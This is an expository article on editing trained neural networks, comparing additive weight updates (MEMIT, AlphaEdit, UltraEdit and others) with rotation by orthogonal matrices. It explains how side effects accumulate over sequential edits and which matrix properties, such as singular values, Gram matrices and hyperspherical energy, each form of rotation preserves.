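# Editing neural networks by rotating weight matrices instead of adding to them

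## How a trained network is edited, and what counts as a side effect

Model editing changes a few chosen behaviours of a trained neural network by altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training, without retraining it from the start. For example, an editor might want to correct a language model's outdated answer about who runs a company, or stop an image generator from copying a living artist's style on request, while leaving everything else unchanged. Most methods add a correction to one or more of the network's weight matrices. Some newer methods instead multiply the matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, did this to change facts in language models, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, did it to remove objects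 and artistic styles from image generators. Both teams argue that addition disturbs properties of the matrix that the network's other abilities depend on, and that rotation preserves those properties.

### Weight matrices and where they sit

A layer of a network takes a list of numbers, the vector x, and returns another list, the vector y. In the simplest case y = Wx, where W is a table of weights with one row for each output neuron and one column for each input. The layer computes the first entry of y by multiplying each entry of x by the matching weight in the first row and adding the products. It computes the other entries the same way from the other rows. If the rows of W are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the input (2, 5) gives the output (6, 5).

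A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, each of which adds its result to the token's vector. The attention part moves information between tokens. Three of its matrices turn token vectors into queries, keys and values; the match between one token's query and another's key decides how much of the other's value flows across, and a fourth matrix maps the mixture back. The feed-forward part works on each token separately:

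m = W_out σ(W_in h)

Here W_in widens the vector h, σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry (for example, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and W_out narrows the result again. The widened vector typically has four times the model's width d, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). At that width, the two feed-forward matrices have 8d² weights and attention has 4d², so about two-thirds of the layer's weights are in the feed-forward matrices.

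Text-to-image diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step, also contain attention. In their cross-attention layers, the queries come from the unfinished picture and the keys and values come from the prompt. The keys and values are k = W_k c and v = W_v c, where c is the text encoder's vector for a piece of the prompt. Because the words affect the picture through W_k and W_v, people who want to change what a word produces usually edit these two matrices.

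### Two routes to W + ΔW

Fine-tuning continues the training. The developer shows the model many examples, measures the error, computes the direction to move each weight to reduce it (the gradient), adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Model editing starts from a short list of target behaviours and often calculates the new weights directly. The two overlap, since a developer can also fine-tune a model on a single sentence, and editing papers regularly use that as a baseline.

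Fine-tuning and editing both normally produce a new matrix of the form W' = W + ΔW. In fine-tuning, ΔW is the sum of all the small steps, while in editing it is computed from a formula. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) includes the addition in its definition of an editing method. Any change to W can be written this way, including a rotation, since the rotated matrix RW equals W + (R − I)W, where I is the identity matrix. Additive and multiplicative editing methods differ in which ΔW they permit.

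### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Editing a behaviour requires some idea of where it sits in the weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of W_in acts as a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching column of W_out is the value the layer adds when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and asked graduate students to read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next token of its key's strongest fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

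Most fact-editing methods use a coarser version of this picture, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. These methods treat the whole vector entering W_out as one key k and the whole vector leaving it as one value v, so that Wk = v, where W is W_out. (These are not the keys and values in attention.) The key encodes a subject, and the value encodes what the model recalls about it. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, give the example of making a model answer that Apple, not Google, developed Chrome. The key for "Chrome" stays the same, and the edit changes W so that this key maps to a new value v*.

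ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, finds the key k by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject and averaging the inputs to W_out at the subject's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find v*, a vector that would make the model predict the new answer if the layer output it at that token. Finally, a formula sets W_out to the matrix that sends k exactly to v* while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

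### The MEMIT objective and its solution

One exact demand is easy to meet, but thousands of them at once would probably conflict or damage the model badly, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built for such batches, therefore settles for a least-squares compromise. It picks the matrix Ŵ that minimizes

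Σ_old ‖Ŵk − v‖² + Σ_new ‖Ŵk − v‖²

The first sum penalizes old keys that lose their old values and the second penalizes new keys that miss their new ones. Stack the old keys and values as the columns of K₀ and V₀, and the new ones as the columns of K₁ and V₁. At the minimum,

Ŵ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

MEMIT assumes that training had already made W the best fit to the old pairs, so that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Writing Ŵ as W + ΔW and subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

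ΔW = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

The first factor is the error that the old weights make on the new facts, K₁ᵀ ties the correction to the new keys, and the inverse shrinks the correction along directions that are common among the old keys. Because nobody has a list of the facts a model stores, Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from a sample of the layer's input vectors on ordinary text. They multiply it by a weight λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count. They also spread the edit over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model), giving each an even share of the remaining error.

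With a single new fact the formula shows what an additive edit does to everything else. Let a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. Then

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + a)

and the layer closes only the fraction a/(1 + a) of the gap between its old output and v*. ROME's update is the same matrix with a in place of 1 + a, which closes the gap completely. Now feed in some other key q. The output moves by (v* − Wk) multiplied by kᵀC₀⁻¹q/(1 + a), and that number is zero only if q happens to be unrelated to k in this particular sense. Old keys keep their values approximately, and each further edit adds another such disturbance, which can build up to serious damage over a long series.

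*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) applies the same least-squares idea to W_k and W_v in image generators. The user supplies a target concept to erase, an anchor concept to replace it and a list of concepts to retain. To erase an artist's style, for instance, the edit changes each matrix so that its output for the artist's name matches its old output for "art", while its outputs for the retained concepts stay the same.

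### Measuring success and side effects

A side effect is any change in the model's behaviour that the edit was not meant to cause. For language models, researchers commonly report three scores per edit and the results of a set of general tests. Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the model's most probable answer is the new one; the ROME and MEMIT papers call it efficacy. Generalization is the same share on rephrased prompts. The two scores can differ widely. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on single facts, with a cap on how far any one weight could move, the model gave the new answer to 92.3% of the original questions but only 47.2% of the paraphrases. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model answers as it did before. For example, after an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model should still answer that Kobe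 Bryant plays basketball.

Locality is the score that bears most directly on side effects, but papers measure it differently. Xu and colleagues define it as agreement between the edited model and its pre-edit version, which in their formula, as written, is the model one edit earlier. Over the 4,000 successive edits in their experiments, a model could in principle agree with its predecessor at each step and still drift far from the original. A related score, specificity, measures whether answers to other questions are correct. GPT-J's specificity went from 27.0% before editing to 26.6% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. The drop looks almost harmless, but the score had little room to fall because the unedited model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Park and colleagues used a different set of facts, kept only prompts that the unedited model answered correctly, and asked about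 neighbouring subjects that share the edited fact's relation and original answer. On these prompts, GPT-J's score fell from 100% to 35.8% after editing with MEMIT. The results don't contradict each other, since the datasets differ, but a locality figure means little without knowing which questions were used to measure it.

General abilities are tasks that have nothing to do with the edited facts. Xu and colleagues use four:

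- deciding whether one sentence follows from another (scored by accuracy)
- answering open-domain questions (exact match with a reference answer)
- summarizing dialogues (ROUGE, which counts words and word sequences shared with a reference summary)
- labelling a text's sentiment as positive or negative (accuracy)

None of these scores measures whether a model also updates answers that depend on the edited fact. If a model is edited to say that Apple developed Chrome, other answers about Chrome and Apple should change too. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention this problem, called ripple effects, in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. If those answers stay the same, the edit may look local even though the model is now inconsistent.

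For image generators, erasure accuracy is the share of pictures generated from prompts for the erased object in which a classifier still recognizes that object, so lower is better. Non-target accuracy is the same share for objects the edit should have spared, so higher is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, turns both into vectors, and the score rises as those vectors point in more similar directions. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a reference set. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector, and FID measures how much the two sets of vectors differ in average and spread, so lower is better.

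FID can stay almost the same even when individual pictures change. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 50 artists from the image generator Stable Diffusion, its FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.10, and its CLIP score barely moved. But LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, was 0.22 between the original and edited models' outputs, up from 0.05 after one erasure. The individual pictures had changed, but the quality of the collection was about the same. After 500 erasures, the quality of the collection fell too, and FID rose to 72.40.

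### The shape of a matrix

The case for rotation rests on a few properties of W that one can picture in two dimensions. As the input x moves around a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the output Wx traces an ellipse (or, in degenerate cases, a line segment or a single point). The singular values of W are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes, and they measure how much W stretches space along its principal directions. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 3 and 1.

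The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values, and here it is √10, or about 3.16. In the picture, it is the distance from the centre of the ellipse to a corner of the rectangle that just encloses it and has sides parallel to its axes. The condition number measures how elongated the ellipse is. It is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. In this example it is 3, and for a circle it would be 1. When it is large, a small change in the output along the short axis can correspond to a large change in the input.

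An orthogonal matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I. In the plane, it either rotates figures about the origin or reflects them across a line through the origin, preserving lengths and angles. Multiplying W by R on the output side, W' = RW, therefore rotates or reflects the ellipse without changing its shape, so the singular values, Frobenius norm and condition number do not change. An additive edit can change all of these. Adding 3 to the top-left entry of the example doubles the condition number to 6 and nearly doubles the norm.

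If we instead rotate the example matrix by 90 degrees, its norm is still √10 and its condition number is still 3, but every output except zero changes. The input (1, 0), which used to give (3, 0), now gives (0, 3), and (0, 1), which used to come out unchanged, now gives (−1, 0). In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a rotation can be far more selective, turning some directions and leaving others fixed, but the norm and condition number alone are not enough to tell which outputs stayed the same. This leaves open which parts of the network's behaviour a rotation-only edit protects and which it can still change.

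## How repeated additive edits damage a model

One additive edit usually does little harm. The trouble comes with sequential editing, in which an editor keeps correcting the same model and each correction starts from the weights that the last one left. After N edits the matrix is

W_N = W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_N

and the small disturbances to other keys have had N chances to add up. Under ROME and MEMIT, language models lose their general abilities within a few hundred edits, as Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. Researchers have linked this collapse to a rising condition number, to a growing norm and to changes in the directions of a layer's neurons relative to one another. A rotation leaves the norm and condition number alone, and on the input side it also keeps the angles between neurons. The case for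 rotation is therefore much stronger if these changes cause the damage than if they only accompany it.

### A rising condition number

Ma and colleagues made the argument about the condition number in 2024, in the paper that introduced an editing method called PRUNE. They consider a stored fact, Wk = v, that is unrelated to the edit. After the edit, the key no longer gives exactly v. Ma and colleagues ask how far the key would have to move for the new matrix to return v again, and they prove an upper bound on that distance. Its leading part is roughly

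‖Δk‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κ ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where κ is the condition number and the size of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The remaining terms also grow with κ.

For example, the matrix with rows (100, 0) and (0, 1) has a condition number of 100, and it sends the key (1, 0) to the value (100, 0). Adding 1 to the bottom-left entry is an edit only 1% as large as the matrix, but it changes the key that produces (100, 0) to (1, −1), a shift as long as the original key. If the rows had been (100, 0) and (0, 100), the same edit would have shifted the key by only 0.01.

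If each edit also raises the condition number, the next one can do more harm. Ma and colleagues edited LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, one fact at a time. The largest singular value of the edited matrix grew while the smallest barely changed, so the condition number rose steeply. The growth came from the sum of the updates, whose largest singular value under MEMIT was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23.4 after 100 and 935 after 200. They attribute this to overlap between edits. If an editor applied the same update ΔW N times, the sum would be NΔW, with singular values N times as large, and edits that resemble one another add up in a similar way.

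PRUNE, which they ran once after the last edit, works on the sum of the updates. It leaves alone every singular value of the sum that is no larger than σ_max, the largest singular value of the original W. It replaces each larger value σ with

σ_max + log_α(σ) − log_α(σ_max)

where α sets how strict the limit is. If σ_max and α were both 10, a singular value of 1,000 would shrink to 12. After 100 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-2 scored close to zero on reasoning, summarization, question answering and inference. With PRUNE, its scores stayed close to those of the unedited model. The relief is temporary, however. When Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of concepts, PRUNE raised efficacy after 200 edits from 10.1% to 35.8%, but it had been 75.7% after 20.

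The argument has a gap, because a layer's keys don't change to compensate for an edit. In the example above, the old key (1, 0) now gives (100, 1) instead of (100, 0), an error of 1% that would be just as small if the condition number were 1. In general, the output for a key k moves by ΔWk, which doesn't depend on the condition number κ. The condition number matters more when an edit to an earlier layer has already shifted the key, since a badly conditioned matrix can magnify the relative error, but the proof covers edits to a single layer. PRUNE's success doesn't settle whether the condition number causes the damage, because shrinking the largest singular values of the summed update lowers the condition number but also makes the update smaller, which limits how far it can move any output.

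### A growing norm

Gupta and colleagues tracked the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices over a much longer series of 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter successor of LLaMA-2. They made the edits in batches of 100, and the norm rose with every batch. By the end, it had grown to more than ten times its original value under MEMIT and had doubled under AlphaEdit, a newer additive method that tries to keep its updates away from old keys.

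The growth matters because the vector that leaves the last layer is a plain sum of the token's starting vector, h₀, and everything the layers have added to it:

h_final = h₀ + (all attention outputs) + (all feed-forward outputs)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If one term grows and the others stay the same, the sum turns towards the growing term. For example, the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length lies 45 degrees from each, but if one becomes ten times longer, the sum lies less than 6 degrees from it. The network rescales the total before predicting the next token, so the other layers contribute a smaller share of it as the edited layers' share grows.

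Gupta and colleagues measured these shares on 30,000 Wikipedia examples, as a percentage of the summed lengths of all the outputs. Layer 8, one of the five edited layers, supplied about 1% in the original model, 7% after the AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after the MEMIT edits. The five edited layers together supplied 85% after the MEMIT edits. They call this "importance hacking". They argue that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers override the rest of the network, which also causes the model to lose its other abilities.

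Gupta and colleagues also found a fault in an earlier step, the search for the new value v*. Llama-3-8B gave facts it had learned in training an average probability of 0.49. After editing, it gave the new facts 0.77 under MEMIT and 0.99 under EMMET, a version of ROME for batches. The search had continued long after the model would have answered correctly. They therefore stopped it at about the point where the new answer became the most probable one on every prompt used in the search. This alone delayed the loss of general abilities under MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with no change to the formula for the weights.

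To test whether norm growth does harm, they added a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the change in W to MEMIT's objective. The update becomes

ΔW = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (λC₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

and only the term λₙI is new. Along directions that the old keys hardly use, C₀ is small and its inverse is large, so MEMIT can make very large changes there at little cost to its objective. The new term puts a ceiling on the inverse. It penalizes distance from the starting weights, not the norm as such, so it would also count against a large rotation.

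After 10,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, Llama-3-8B edited with plain MEMIT assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 49.7% of cases. Adding the penalty raised this to 85.7%, and adding early stopping as well raised it to 88.8%. The combined method, ENCORE, also kept the model's average score on six general tasks close to its original level throughout.

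This is an experiment on the suspected cause, so it is better evidence than a correlation. But several results suggest that norm growth is only part of the problem:

- With the penalty alone, Llama-3-8B's text was as repetitive as under plain MEMIT (367 against 373 on a measure of variety). Adding early stopping raised the figure to 524.
- On ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions, the penalty lowered the edit score for Llama-3-8B from 96.5% to 90.4%.
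- With EMMET, the penalty brought no appreciable gain in general abilities at any strength reported, and a strong penalty made the edits worse.
- AlphaEdit already includes a penalty of this kind, and its norm doubled anyway.

Gupta and colleagues leave open why the penalty suits MEMIT and not the others.

### Changes in hyperspherical energy

Hyperspherical energy measures how unevenly the directions of a layer's neurons (the rows of W) cover a sphere; the next section gives its formula. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tracked it over 5,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, comparing six methods that included fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit. Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and drops in editing performance coincided with rapid shifts in energy. AlphaEdit kept the energy steadiest and lasted longest. Changes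 in energy between consecutive batches also correlated with changes in efficacy and generalization.

These findings are correlations, and they have an obvious alternative explanation. A violent update would turn many neurons and overwrite many stored facts at once, even if the angles between neurons had no effect on the facts. Liu and colleagues try to close this gap with a theorem:

ΔV ≥ (ΔHE / K)²

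Here ΔHE is the change in energy, K depends only on the original weights, and ΔV is the total squared change in the layer's outputs. The theorem assumes that the edit is small and that the inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each input dimension. For such inputs, ΔV equals the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW, so an edit can't change the energy much without being large.

The converse does not hold, because an edit can leave the energy unchanged and still change almost every output, as a large rotation on the input side does. Real keys also favour some directions over others, so the size of ΔW is a rough guide to how an edit affects stored facts. And the proof uses the neurons' full weight vectors instead of their directions, so the energy in the theorem changes even if the vectors only get longer.

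Their method, SPHERE, changes the update that another editor has computed. It finds the input directions along which the rows of W mainly lie, which are the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW, and stacks them as the columns of a matrix U. The edited matrix is then

W' = W + ΔW(I − αUUᵀ)

With α = 1, the update has no effect along those directions, while a smaller α weakens the effect without removing it. The edit is still additive. On Llama-3-8B, the extra step took about 3% of the total editing time.

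Liu and colleagues combined SPHERE with AlphaEdit and made 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. Efficacy rose from 4.4% with AlphaEdit alone to 52.9%. Specificity rose from 0.6% to 5.0%, still far below the unedited model's 18.1%. On four general tasks, the model edited with SPHERE and AlphaEdit kept its original performance, while the scores of models edited with the other methods fell towards zero. Adding SPHERE to older methods improved efficacy after 3,000 edits by an average of 49% relative to the original methods.

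SPHERE intervenes on the energy, but its projection also shrinks each update by removing the part that lies where the original weights are strongest. The gains could therefore come from steadier energy, smaller updates or less interference with inputs that the layer relies on. A cleaner test would compare edits of equal size that insert the same facts and differ only in their effect on the energy.

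### Edits that avoid the old keys

A weight matrix's norm and condition number can grow without necessarily damaging what the layer stores. For example, adding 29 to the bottom-right entry of the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) raises the norm from about 3 to about 30 and the condition number from 3 to 10. The input (1, 0) still gives (3, 0), because the update acts only on the second input coordinate, which is zero for this input.

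AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to a whole collection of old keys. It uses a projection P that removes from any input whatever lies along those keys, so that PK₀ = 0. It then looks for an update of the form ΔWP. Since

(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀

the old keys keep their values exactly, however large ΔW is. Mathematicians call the inputs that a matrix sends to zero its null space, and the old keys lie in the null space of the update. MEMIT has to trade the old facts against the new ones, while AlphaEdit fixes the old outputs first and fits the new facts with the freedom that is left.

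The guarantee covers only the keys used to compute P. The method relies on directions that those keys use little or not at all, and new facts have to share these directions. If the keys pointed in every direction, no edit would be possible. The edited layers can also still come to dominate the residual stream, as they began to do in the measurements of Gupta and colleagues.

In practice, AlphaEdit lasts much longer than MEMIT, but its success varies with the data and the model. After 15,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured 86.6% efficacy, while specificity had fallen from 38.0% to 28.8%. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found similar results after 20,000 edits to the instruction-tuned version, with 86.1% efficacy and specificity down from 38.9% to 26.3%. After the same number of edits to Mistral-7B, every score was zero.

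Some of this decline comes from overshooting in the search for v*, not from the way AlphaEdit changes the weights. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the search early, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 88.4% of CounterFact edits after 10,000 edits, up from 72.7%. A rotation that aimed at the same overshot values would have the same problem.

### Edits that do not pile up

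The additive editors that keep working over the longest runs of edits control how successive updates combine. Ma, Chen and colleagues studied two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, both from 2025, and attributed this to a shared step they call lifelong normalization.

For each new fact, the editor computes a gradient g, which tells it how a change in the layer's output would affect the model's error on that fact. It subtracts the average of all such gradients in the series so far and divides each entry by its standard deviation over the same series. In UltraEdit, this standardized gradient, reversed and multiplied by a step size, becomes the desired change in the output. RLEdit first passes it through an auxiliary network. If T holds the desired changes as columns and K₁ the keys of the new facts, the update is

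ΔW = T K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The term λI limits the size of the update, much as λₙI does in ENCORE. Nothing in the formula refers to old keys.

Subtracting the average matters because of the overlap that PRUNE raises as a concern. If every edit pushes the output partly in some common direction, those pushes add up over a long series, while the parts specific to each fact point in many different directions and largely don't. With the common push gone, updates for unrelated facts should be nearly orthogonal to one another. Here "orthogonal" means that two updates, read as long lists of numbers, are perpendicular, which is a different sense from the one in "orthogonal matrix". The sum of 10,000 updates of equal size is 10,000 times as large as one of them if they all point the same way, but only 100 times as large if they are perpendicular to one another.

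Ma, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected size of each update stays bounded and that the expected overlap between updates for unrelated facts shrinks towards zero as the series goes on. The bound applies only to individual updates, so the total change can keep growing, though more slowly. The proof assumes that the gradients' average and spread drift less and less over time. Their true values can't be observed, so Ma, Chen and colleagues checked the running estimates, which did settle down. They also measured the updates over 20,000 ZsRE edits. On GPT-J, successive updates from UltraEdit stayed close to perpendicular. On Llama-3, the size of UltraEdit's updates stayed bounded, while AlphaEdit's grew steadily.

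The theory also explains why, with lifelong normalization, a model did better on the second half of a series of edits if the editor had made the first half too. Earlier edits give the editor a better estimate of the average to subtract. Ma, Chen and colleagues used this finding in StableEdit, a version of UltraEdit that begins with a batch of warm-up edits (2,000 in their standard tests). StableEdit also corrects for correlations between the entries of the gradient, whereas UltraEdit rescales each entry separately.

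| Method, after 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 49.5 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 48.2 |

Models edited with UltraEdit, RLEdit or StableEdit largely kept their scores on five language-understanding tasks through 30,000 edits. After 500,000 edits from a dataset of real changes in Wikidata, efficacy on the same model was still 72.4% with StableEdit and 69.0% with UltraEdit.

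Both editors raised the specificity score about ten points above the unedited model's, so the edits must have changed the answers to many questions they were not meant to affect. The new answers were more often correct, perhaps because the model had learned the style of answer that the dataset expects, but under a strict definition of locality these changes are still side effects.

The evidence that normalization itself prevents damage is also weaker than the reported results suggest. When Ma, Chen and colleagues removed it from StableEdit, efficacy on Mistral-7B fell from 78.9% to 39.1% and specificity from 47.4% to 41.6%. These lower scores, which they report as a dramatic collapse, are the same as the unedited model's. Without normalization the edits had almost no effect, probably because the tiny step size suits only standardized gradients. The experiment therefore shows that StableEdit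 needs normalization to write new facts. The evidence for a protective effect comes from the measured updates and from comparisons with AlphaEdit and MEMIT, which differ from StableEdit in several other ways.

### Whether addition is to blame

UltraEdit and StableEdit add ΔW to W just as MEMIT does, and the models they edit keep working for tens of thousands of edits. Addition alone therefore cannot explain why older methods destroy a model after a few hundred. The experiments suggest that the older methods fail because their updates share directions and accumulate, go too far toward target values, and act on inputs that the rest of the model needs.

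A rotation addresses some of these faults. With output-side multiplication, W' = RW, every input's output keeps exactly the same length. This prevents the matrix from gaining influence over the residual stream by producing longer vectors, which ENCORE only discourages. But rotations can also accumulate. Ninety one-degree turns in the same direction make a quarter turn, which moves the stored values away from where they began even though the norm and condition number stay constant. Output-side multiplication also doesn't hold the energy fixed, because it mixes the rows of W and so generally changes the angles between neurons. To show that multiplying is better than adding, an experiment would have to compare rotation with additive editors that already keep their updates small and nearly perpendicular, over equally long series of edits, because beating MEMIT alone would not show this.

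## What multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves

Orthogonal matrices can multiply W on the output side (RW), the input side (WR) or both (LWR). All three preserve the singular values of W, but which lengths and angles they preserve depends on the side. Some papers on orthogonal editing cite a guarantee for one side while rotating on the other.

### Why the singular values stay the same

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is zero except for the singular values along its diagonal. In other words, W turns (or reflects) the input, stretches it along the coordinate axes and turns the result. Multiplying by orthogonal matrices on both sides gives

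LWR = (LU) Σ (VᵀR)

Let a weight matrix W have the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and let L and R be orthogonal matrices. Then LWR = (LU)Σ(VᵀR). The product LU is orthogonal because (LU)ᵀ(LU) = UᵀLᵀLU = UᵀU = I, and VᵀR is orthogonal for the same reason. The right-hand side is therefore a singular value decomposition of LWR, with the same Σ as W. Setting L or R to the identity shows that multiplying on only one side also preserves the singular values. The Frobenius norm and the condition number depend only on the singular values, so they stay the same too.

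Xu and colleagues prove that multiplying a weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix on the output side preserves its norm and condition number. They illustrate this on LLaMA3-8B by multiplying a weight matrix by a series of random orthogonal matrices. Both quantities stayed constant, but they rose steeply under ROME and MEMIT. The comparison confirms the algebra but doesn't show that rotation works for editing, because a long series of random rotations would also scramble the layer's outputs.

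The guarantee holds for any number of edits. After N output-side rotations the matrix is R_N…R₂R₁W, and the product of the rotations is a single orthogonal matrix. The norm after 10,000 edits therefore equals the original norm, apart from rounding errors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, point out that rotations learned for several tasks could be combined by multiplying them. They leave open whether the product would retain what the model learned for each task.

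### What each side keeps

A Gram matrix is the table of inner products between a set of vectors, which fixes all their lengths and mutual angles. W has two of them: WᵀW for its columns and WWᵀ for its rows. On the output side,

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

so the columns keep their lengths and angles. The same is true of the layer's outputs. For any two inputs x and x′, the inner product of the new outputs is xᵀWᵀWx′, which is also the inner product of the old ones. Every output keeps its length, and every pair of outputs stays the same distance apart.

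Preserving distances also limits what an edit can do. Suppose an editor wants an image generator to treat "cat" as "dog". An output-side rotation cannot move the layer's output for "cat" exactly onto its output for "dog" while leaving "dog" where it was, because the distance between the two outputs would have to shrink to zero.

On the input side,

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

and now the rows, which are the neurons' weight vectors, keep their lengths and angles. The outputs have no such protection. Since WRx = W(Rx), the layer responds to x as it used to respond to Rx. The range of possible outputs is the same, but they belong to different inputs, and the output for a particular x can become longer or shorter.

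Rotating W on both sides to get LWR turns the Gram matrices WᵀW and WWᵀ into Rᵀ(WᵀW)R and L(WWᵀ)Lᵀ. In general, this changes both Gram matrices and preserves only the singular values of W.

The converses also hold. If a matrix M has the same shape as W and MᵀM = WᵀW, then M = RW for some orthogonal R. If MMᵀ = WWᵀ, then M = WR for some orthogonal R, and if M and W have the same singular values, then M = LWR for some orthogonal L and R. The preserved quantities therefore determine exactly which matrices an editor can reach by orthogonal multiplication.

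### Hyperspherical energy

If w_i is the i-th row of W and ŵ_i = w_i/‖w_i‖ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the layer's hyperspherical energy is

HE(W) = Σ_{i≠j} 1 / ‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖

Two neurons that point in nearly the same direction are close together on the sphere, so they add a large term to the energy. The distance between two neurons at an angle θ is √(2(1 − cos θ)), so the energy depends only on the angles between neurons.

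*Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure. It is based on the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. Large networks tend to have many neurons that point in similar directions and so do redundant work. Adding the energy to the training objective as a penalty pushes such neurons apart. The rescaling to length 1 is essential, because otherwise training could lower the energy by lengthening every weight vector. The paper also defines versions that raise each distance to another power or replace it with its logarithm.

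As the number of neurons grows, the arrangement with the lowest energy approaches a uniform spread over the sphere (*Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity*, 2021). There is also some evidence that lower energy improves accuracy. In *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019), Lin, Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without a penalty on this energy. Those trained with the penalty had lower energy and made fewer errors on test images.

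Rotation was first used in this line of work to hold the energy fixed. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws a layer's neurons at random, which gives them low energy on average, and then learns only a rotation shared by all of them. Qiu and colleagues applied the idea to trained models, but they aimed to keep the energy at its value after training rather than to make it low. They hypothesized that the angles between neurons hold much of the network's knowledge, and they warn that minimizing the energy at this stage could destroy it.

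An input-side rotation turns each neuron w_i into Rᵀw_i. Since

‖Rᵀŵ_i − Rᵀŵ_j‖ = ‖Rᵀ(ŵ_i − ŵ_j)‖ = ‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖

every term of the energy stays the same. An output-side rotation instead replaces each neuron with a weighted mixture of all the neurons, which usually changes the angles between them. One exception is a layer whose rows are all perpendicular and equally long, since they remain so under any output-side rotation.

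### A worked example

Let W = diag(2, 1), the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let R be a rotation by 45 degrees, with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Rotating on the output side gives RW, with rows (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71). Rotating on the input side gives WR, with rows (1.41, −1.41) and (0.71, 0.71). The last column of the table shows the result of using the same R on both sides.

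| | W | RW | WR | RWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Lengths of the columns | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1.58, 1.58 | 1.58, 1.58 |
| Angle between the columns | 90° | 90° | 127° | 127° |
| Lengths of the rows (neurons) | 2, 1 | 1.58, 1.58 | 2, 1 | 1.58, 1.58 |
| Angle between the rows | 90° | 53° | 90° | 53° |
| Hyperspherical energy | 1.41 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 2.24 |

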